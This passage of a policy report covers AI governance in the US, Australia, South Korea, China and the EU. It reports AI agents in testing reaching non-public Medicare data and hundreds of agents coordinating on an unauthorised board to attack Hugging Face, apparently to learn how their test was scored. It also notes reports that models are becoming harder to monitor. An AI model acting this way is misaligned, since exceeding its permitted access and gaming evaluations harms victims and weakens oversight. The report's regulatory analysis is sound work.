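Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials can use the second power by letter, without first publishing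 a rule.

Both provisions fit the case awkwardly. The second concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick applied it to Canadians and Britons too. It was also doubtful that using a model counts as an export, because a person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

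The department's best reply is probably that a rival could use distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers and rejects this argument. The regulations already exclude compiled software from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. On these arguments, the department had the weaker case, at least for users in the United States.

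The order's legal weakness did not help Anthropic much. The company objected publicly but complied the same day, as most companies facing criminal penalties would. Instead, one of its customers sued on 23 June to overturn the order. That customer, Legion LegalTech, used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily.

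The executive order, signed ten days before the letter, had disclaimed mandatory licensing. The order and the letter do not formally conflict, because the disclaimer covered only one section and the order left the departments' existing legal powers intact. But a developer would have been wrong to read the order as a promise that oversight would be voluntary.

### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the remaining controls. His letter said Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks itself, report malicious activity to the government, and extend the cooperation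 on releases to future models, according to a Reuters report quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government tests. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refused harmless programming requests more often. Some of the promises built on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so they were not all a result of the order.

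It is much harder to tell whether the order made anyone safer. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the exploit in Amazon's report. It also said that the department's own researchers at CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of its tests and of what officials told it, and the department did not publish its evidence. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source press report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says that nobody raised this with it.

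The order also changed the meaning of later requests. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In form the request was administrative guidance, like the Cabinet Office's to OpenAI over Sora 2, but it came two weeks after a competitor had lost its newest models overnight. OpenAI might well have agreed anyway, since it was also helping to design the voluntary framework, although Altman said he disliked the government picking customers.

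Ayres and Braithwaite would probably approve of a credible threat behind voluntary testing, but they wanted regulators to escalate in steps. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass before the shutdown. It had also tested its safeguards with the government, yet both models were shut down within three days of release. Companies may cooperate more after such an episode because they fear another order. They may also become more careful about what they report, particularly when a partner's security research led to the order, as it did here.

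### The Medicare breach

On 18 June, while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, its agent reached non-public statistics on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI said that the model was searching for answers and did not access personal health records. The table lists the breach alongside the July attack on Hugging Face.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
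|---|---|---|
| Breach | 18 June | 11–13 July |
| OpenAI learned of its agents' role | August | 20 July |
| First notice or disclosure | OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September | Hugging Face went public on 16 July |
| Later scrutiny | Government taskforce and parliamentary inquiry | Reports by METR and Redwood Research on 26 August |

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, it might have found the breach much later or not at all. After the discovery, OpenAI wrote to a publicly available email address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach in late September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

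At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the company's response "not good enough". He said staff had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

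No Australian law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach. Existing reporting duties fall mainly on organisations that hold personal data or run critical infrastructure. In this case that was the victim, Services Australia, which runs Medicare and could not report a breach it had not noticed. Officials were also considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The main Australian offences of unauthorised access generally require a person to have intended the access, which would be difficult to prove if an AI agent acted on its own.

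The joint parliamentary committee had limited powers. Australian committees can usually require people in the country to testify and produce documents, but they cannot fine a company or order it to change how it trains models. They also have little power over people abroad. Altman declined to appear, and Kwon flew in from the United States. The members largely had to trust Anthropic's statement to the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases.

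The inquiry did get OpenAI to describe its changes in public. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the company now monitors training models in real time during tests and notifies victims before it fully understands an incident. It had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, a large improvement on the Medicare case, though the company was under intense scrutiny at the time. OpenAI was also reviewing tests going back to November 2025, which cost more than $500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide.

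By the time of the hearing, the government had set up a taskforce and was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents. Kwon supported mandatory reporting because it would set clear expectations, whereas OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary conduct. This is a good argument for a legal duty even if the company acted in good faith. Engineers who discover a breach need to know whom to tell and how soon, and a statute can specify both in advance. Some American states have already passed laws requiring such reports.

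### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face was in a stronger position than the Australian government because it detected the intrusion itself. It told the public four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI therefore could not keep the attack secret, though it could still decide how much to explain.

METR, an outside evaluator, then found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. A victim could hardly have discovered this from its own server logs. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to do so, and called its investigation brief.

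The two incidents suggest that voluntary disclosure works better when the victim already knows something. The evidence is thin, because both incidents involved the same company within a month and the attack on Hugging Face was far larger than the other. But when only the developer knows about a breach, it has a clear incentive to stay silent, since telling the victim brings bad publicity and perhaps legal trouble, while silence has no consequences unless somebody finds out.

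American agencies responded to runaway agents with more soft law. On 16 October CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Under these practices, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should limit what agents can reach, prepare ways to shut them down, and share details of incidents and near misses with the government. They should also inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". OpenAI could have claimed that 10 September was as early as feasible, since its staff were still establishing the facts.

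### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman endorsed in September might reduce this dependence on what a company chooses to disclose, because they could see a failed test or an escaped agent while the company was still investigating. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

The value of the promise depends on its terms. An evaluator who could read internal logs but had to keep them confidential would have been little use to Services Australia. One who could alert a government directly would have been far more useful, but a company might then restrict what the evaluator saw. The evaluator's employer also matters, because a company can end a contract with a private organisation more easily than it can remove a government inspector with a statutory right of entry.

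Most progress since September has been on outside auditing in general. The October practices recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators, but neither they nor the White House accord requires anyone to work inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI could meet the accord's year-end deadline for hiring an auditor by choosing a firm that visits twice a year and reads what the company gives it.

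## South Korea and China: ministries with formal powers in reserve

The US government found its strongest power over Anthropic in an export law, whereas South Korea and China have laws written for AI. Private lawsuits play little part in either country's system, and officials still do much of their work through advice and requests. But a company that refuses a request knows that the same officials can inspect its offices or, in China, suspend its service.

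### What South Korea requires of the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. Under Article 32, the developer of a very large model must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The developer must also send the results to the ministry, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*.

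Few models are covered, because a model must meet three conditions at once. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists them as training with at least 10^26 operations, use of cutting-edge technology, and likely widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* says officials considered the American threshold, which is also 10^26 operations.

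According to ZDNet Korea, the ministry has said that reaching 10^26 operations would take tens of thousands of graphics processors running for months, and that in practice the duty covers no Korean company. The hardware estimate is reasonable if a modern chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, because 30,000 of them would then need about 96 days.

In September 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that no foreign model met the standard either. That was doubtful even then, since the research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used several times the threshold amount of computation to train Grok 3, which it released that February. If the safety duty applies to anyone, it therefore applies to foreign developers, over whom the ministry has the least influence. The Korean companies that depend on the ministry for funding and contracts fall below the threshold.

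To make foreign companies easier to reach, the Act requires a company with no Korean office to appoint a local representative if its revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, its AI services earned at least 10 billion won, or more than a million people in Korea used them on an average day. The representative submits the safety results and gives officials someone to contact.

### The fine and the order

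When the ministry suspects a breach, Article 40 lets it inspect the company's premises, demand data and examine records. It can then order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. Article 43 sets fines of up to 30 million won for disobeying such an order, failing to tell users that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, or failing to appoint a representative. Neglecting the safety duty under Article 32 is not on this list, so the ministry must first issue an order and can fine the developer only for defying it, much as the Japanese government has proposed.

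The maximum fine of 30 million won is about 20,000 US dollars, probably less than the cost of legal advice on whether to obey the order. A company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won takes in that much in about sixteen minutes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or the amount of the fine roughly every two seconds. Even if the ministry could impose the fine every day for a year, Alphabet would pay only about $7 million. Lee (2026) concludes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the fine would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies.

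As in Japan's proposal, the order is more likely than the fine to change a large developer's behaviour, because stopping a service costs far more than 30 million won. A Korean company has a further reason to obey, because the ministry hands out research money and training data. Government agencies buying high-impact AI (systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights) must also give priority to products whose makers have assessed the effects on people's rights. A foreign developer that wants neither the ministry's support nor government sales could ignore the order and pay the small fine.

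A case under another Korean law suggests that larger penalties can make companies more willing to follow guidance. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot in South Korea on the privacy regulator's recommendation. The app returned to Korean app stores in late April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy. In form this was administrative guidance, but the privacy law allowed fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's revenue. For a company earning 1 trillion won a year, that is a thousand times the maximum under the AI Basic Act. DeepSeek may also have wanted to avoid bad publicity while several other governments were restricting it, and the pause was fairly easy to accept because existing users could keep using the app.

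### A year without fines

For now, the ministry is hardly using even the powers it has. It promised a grace period of at least one year for both investigations and fines. Until at least January 2027, it plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations.

Small companies had a good case for more time. In a December 2025 survey that Lee cites, 98 per cent of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. That argument hardly applies to a developer that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The exceptions mostly cover harm that has already happened, a weakness they share with Article 16 of Japan's Act.

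Meanwhile, the Act works largely as guidance. The technology newspaper ETNews reported that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, and that 212 of them concerned the duty to tell users about AI and label its output. Companies can also ask the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact, but Seoul Shinmun, a national daily, reported only about ten such requests. The ministry was revising its guidelines on high-impact systems and hoped to finish in January 2027. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said Korea was in no position to slow its development of AI.

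### What the review has changed

The ministry began reviewing the Act in March 2026, two months after it took effect. It listed five possible amendments, one of which would replace the computation threshold with a test of actual risk. Such a test could cover smaller models with dangerous abilities, but companies would find it harder to tell in advance whether the law applied to them. The ministry presented the five amendments as examples of what it had heard in consultations, not as settled policy, and planned to begin reforms in the last quarter of the year.

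Members of parliament have been quicker to propose changes. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would require companies to limit an AI agent's permissions in advance.

The government has so far adopted more modest changes. Amendments in force since July promote AI in public services, and an October bill on sharing training data was due to take effect in April 2027, according to the news agency Newspim. On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should generally amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones. It also planned a task force to identify ten priorities for superintelligence by June 2027. The accounts of the meeting in OhmyNews and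 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동* mention no decision on the threshold.

The ministry can also change the law's effect without going through parliament. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that the ministry used its own rules to turn an Act meant to protect people affected by AI into one that mainly protects AI's users, including businesses. When an employer uses AI in hiring, the employer is the user and the job applicant is the affected person. Park's criticism has some weight because a ministry that writes the rules for an industry it also promotes has an obvious reason to keep them light.

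Injured people can do little to correct this through the Act. No article title in its official English text refers to damages or private suits (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). In Lee's example of Grok's sexualised images, the Act would require a label but would not protect the victims, who would have to rely on criminal law or general civil law.

### Permission to operate in China

China has no single AI law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has instead issued rules for particular uses, often jointly with other departments. The rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people, which officials take to include most chatbots.

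The "filing" process works much more like a licence than a formality. The developer tests its own model, then sends the provincial office of the regulator its assessment, its test questions and a list of blocked keywords. Officials try the model themselves and pass the application to the national office. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after getting approval. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

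A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, describes the tests in detail. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and privacy breaches. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The last limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

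A company that breaks the generative AI rules can face penalties under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws set no penalty, officials may warn the company, criticise it publicly and order a correction. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. In a private claim decided in February 2024, an internet court in Guangzhou ordered an AI service to pay 10,000 yuan for producing pictures of the Japanese character Ultraman. A large developer is unlikely to worry about awards of that size nearly as much as a suspension.

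### Regulatory interviews

Chinese officials can call a regulatory interview, or *yuetan*, which is stronger than an informal warning but milder than a suspension. They summon a company's managers, describe the problem and tell them to fix it. The interview carries no penalty, but officials can impose one afterward. The internet regulator set out its procedure for interviewing news sites in 2015, and the Cybersecurity Law allows officials to summon network operators over serious security risks.

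The industry ministry summoned the social media company Momo to such an interview on 3 September 2019. Momo's new app, Zao, used AI to put a user's face into film scenes and had become very popular within days. Users had then noticed that the terms gave the company permanent and transferable rights over their pictures. The ministry told Momo to examine its practices, follow the law on personal data and assess the security of its new technology. Momo changed the terms and promised to delete pictures from its servers when users removed them. The ministry announced no fine, and the app stayed available.

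As with Sora 2, officials deserve only part of the credit, because Momo had started revising the terms before the meeting in response to users' anger. But Momo did attend when summoned, whereas X left Japan's questions unanswered. Chinese regulators issued binding rules on deepfakes in 2022, so they did not regard interviews as enough for the whole industry.

### Why ByteDance and Alibaba closed their companions

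In July 2026 companies gave up far more than Momo had, this time because of binding rules. The internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other departments on 10 April 2026, to take effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction, but not ordinary customer service. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must carry out safety assessments, take steps against addiction and give extra protection to children and older people. The rules forbid virtual partners for minors, as the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported, but not for adults.

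ByteDance and Alibaba nevertheless announced in early July that they would remove custom AI characters for adults as well, by the 15th. Their AI assistants, Doubao and Qwen, had let users design characters with their own personalities. Tencent had withdrawn a similar feature in June, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026). Users protested over losing their chat histories. One woman told Fortune (2026) that it felt as if her parents had forced her and her AI character apart.

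The companies blamed uncertainty about the new rules, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*. That explanation is believable because users had made the characters themselves. The companies would have had to check an enormous number of them, and one mistake might have put the whole assistant at risk. They had less to lose by closing a side feature than by risking a suspension of Doubao or Qwen. The decision would have been harder if the regulator had objected to the main product.

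A regulator that controls permission to operate can therefore get companies to comply before a deadline and do more than its rules literally require. This might be useful against a model that helps people attack hospitals. But the same caution led companies to remove a service that adults could lawfully use, and those adults had no practical way to make the companies restore it.

### What China checks for catastrophic risk

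Chinese officials have taken an interest in catastrophic risk. A national standards committee published an AI safety framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Both versions are soft law, and both discuss the misuse of AI to make weapons and the possibility that people could lose control of it. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with safety frameworks, none of them Chinese.

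The binding filing process focuses instead on a model's output. Most of the 31 risks in the 2024 document concern output, and none of the test scores measures how well a model could break into a network or help build a biological weapon. The generative AI rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China. A Chinese developer would therefore not have needed to file for a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, although hacking laws would still apply. The filing does not cover people abroad who download a Chinese model and run it themselves.

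Officials may still ask developers about these dangers in interviews and provincial reviews, which leave few public records. The regulator's public list of filings names each service and its developer but omits test results, rejected applications and any changes that officials demanded. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government has tested a leading Chinese model for these abilities before its release, or what officials would do if a model failed.

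## The European Union: a voluntary code with fines behind it

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can now fine companies that neglect them. The EU does not approve these models in advance, whereas Chinese officials approve chatbots before the public can use them. The Act leaves most of the practical detail to a code of practice, which companies may refuse to sign.

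### Duties in the Act, detail in the code

Article 53 of the Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. They must document each model, give information to businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold Japanese officials considered for their own bill. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

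These duties are short and leave much open. Article 55, for example, requires state-of-the-art testing but doesn't name a test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

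A developer that follows the safety chapter writes a framework for managing severe risks, much like the ones companies promised at the Seoul summit. It also sends a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, and has outside experts test the model unless an exception applies. The security measures in ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* include multi-factor authentication and strict control over staff accounts. The developer should send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took more than five days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach.

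Lawmakers and drafters disagreed about which risks the code should cover. In March 2025 the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the Act's systemic risks include risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The final code requires companies to consider such risks, but only four automatically go through its full risk-management process: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

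### What a company gains by signing

Most leading Western developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the copyright provisions. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not among the first signatories.

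A company that refuses the code is still bound by the Act. Meta must meet Articles 53 and 55, and xAI must meet the duties on transparency and copyright, but each has to convince the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. This resembles a "comply or explain" rule, except that the explanation has to satisfy a regulator that can impose a fine.

Oversight is easier for signatories because the AI Office mainly checks whether they are following the code. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Christoph notes that the Commission promises in its guidelines to trust signatories more, and says other companies should expect to receive more requests for information and to answer in more detail. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing the code does not create a safe harbour, so a signatory that breaks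 the Act can still be fined.

These benefits are modest, and no fine was possible for the first year. Companies may have signed because they already did much of what the code asks, or because they knew when the Commission's powers would begin. Meta refused to sign, so the regulatory threat was not strong enough to persuade every company.

### The cooperative year

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In between, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers shared information and officials suggested improvements. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the supervision in that period as very cooperative. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August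 2027 to comply.

The dialogues produced few public results, so outsiders can't tell how much developers changed. The limits of the arrangement became clearer in 2026, when European officials wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the Commission had no power to demand it. In July, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) still described the EU as relying on negotiated access to American models. This put European officials in much the same position as British and American testers.

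Officials confirmed at the end of July, two days before the Commission gained its powers, that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them on the summer's hacking incidents, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies knew by then that the Commission would soon be able to compel answers, so the briefings are weak evidence of what they would have disclosed to an authority with no prospect of that power.

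### What changed on 2 August 2026

The Commission can now escalate through several steps. It can request documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and demand access to it, including its source code. It can then require the developer under Article 93 to comply or to reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

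A developer can also offer commitments during this informal process. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and close the matter. The White House accord and the testing agreements in Britain and the United States contain no enforceable commitments.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for ignoring a request for information, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* has the same 3 per cent limit for that. Three per cent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue would be about 10.5 billion dollars, roughly half a million times the maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act. The Commission imposes the fine itself, so a developer cannot benefit from settling in the member state with the most lenient regulator, as critics often say companies do under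 European privacy law.

This resembles the enforcement pyramid Ayres and Braithwaite described, with its middle steps in place. The Commission also wants most cases to end at the bottom, through dialogue. In its guidance, it calls the dialogues its "first tool of choice" and expects to intensify them, keeping its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues.

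Some frontier developers received no request about safety. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Cooperation spared these companies a formal inquiry, at least at first. It also makes it harder for outsiders to judge what the Commission knows about them, because the dialogues are confidential and nobody has published a list of the companies that received requests.

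The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is misleading. A model developer, however, can be fined for not answering, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91. Mondaq therefore treats the August requests as legally binding.

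All the companies replied, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. X had left the Japanese Cabinet Office's questions unanswered in January. The two cases differ in the type of questions as well as the size of the penalty, since X was asked about a scandal and most of these companies were asked routine questions. But the comparison supports the Japanese government's plan to penalise companies that ignore a demand for a report.

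The Commission then focused on the escaped agents. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers needed "to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents, and on 6 November it sent both further questions.

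The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, which ones affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had sent incident reports, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

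A binding duty to report is of limited use when the company has not noticed the incident, as happened at first with the Medicare breach. A deadline that starts when the company learns of a breach does not make it look for one. The Commission's questions may be more useful here, because a company that must state the total number of incidents has a reason to look for them.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, ordered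 any measure or fined anyone under the rules for models, although some headlines in October had announced an "investigation".

### Models that escape during testing

If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies have a serious defence. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a test. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover these incidents.

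Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's answer that the Commission will not apply the rules inside the test, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market. This policy is sensible, but the exemption does not explicitly contain such an exception. Bloomberg's sources describe a different argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument has better support in the text, because Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it.

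Even the second argument has a weakness. Article 55 is about models with systemic risk that a company places on the EU market, so a developer could reply that it did not yet cover an unreleased model. The answer matters well beyond these two companies, because if the exemption covers escapes, the Commission would have the least authority when developers know least about what a model can do.

### Who may complain

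A hospital hit by an AI-assisted attack would have little standing under the rules for models. Article 89(2) gives the right to complain only to "downstream providers", businesses that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to explain why they qualify, and a hospital that was only a victim would not qualify. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes other channels, which cover different people and subjects.

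| Who | What they can report | Where |
|---|---|---|
| A business building on the model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | AI Office, under its own name |
| Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers of AI systems | AI Office or a national authority |
| People working with a developer | Possible breaches concerning models or systems | AI Office, anonymously if they wish |

The hospital could complain to the AI Office about ChatGPT, for example, because ChatGPT is a system built on a model from the same company. But the strictest duties on catastrophic risk apply to the model, and the hospital would have no formal right to complain about those. It could still write to the Commission about them. Even a downstream business, which has that right, can't make the Commission open a case.

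The Act contains no express private right of action for breaches of the model rules, but EU law sometimes allows people to rely on a regulation in a national court without one. When a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission said people could enforce it directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It has made no similar statement about Article 55, and the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the model rules. A claim by an individual would therefore be difficult, although no court has settled the point.

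Consumer organisations have a somewhat better chance. Approved organisations can enforce the Act in court on behalf of consumers, because it was added to the list of laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive. They would need to show harm to consumers' collective interests, which is easier for a misleading chatbot than for an attack on one hospital.

### The liability law that never passed

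The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, from September 2022, would have helped injured people bring claims based on fault, such as negligence. It would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

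The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Its official reason was that it foresaw no agreement on the text. Governments and companies had also questioned whether the EU needed a second liability law so soon after revising the one on products, and the Commission was trying to simplify its digital rules. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, accused the Commission of giving in to the technology industry. His accusation was plausible because the announcement came a day after the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation at the Paris AI summit, but the proposal had long been stuck by then.

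In October 2026, members of the European Parliament from the centrist parties that usually support the Commission's president split over whether to revive AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would excuse as innovation.

### What injured people can claim from December

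The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, remains in place. It requires national law to treat software, including software used over the internet, as a product, and to treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless.

The directive addresses two problems that defeated many earlier claims, one of which is access to evidence. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an Irish law firm's briefing, adds that defendants can also seek disclosure from claimants. This is narrower than American discovery, but the families at Minamata had no comparable way to obtain documents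 in 1959.

The other problem is proof. A court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption. A Commission finding that a developer had breached the AI Act might help a claimant show that a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement, but courts have not yet decided whether Article 55 duties count as product safety requirements.

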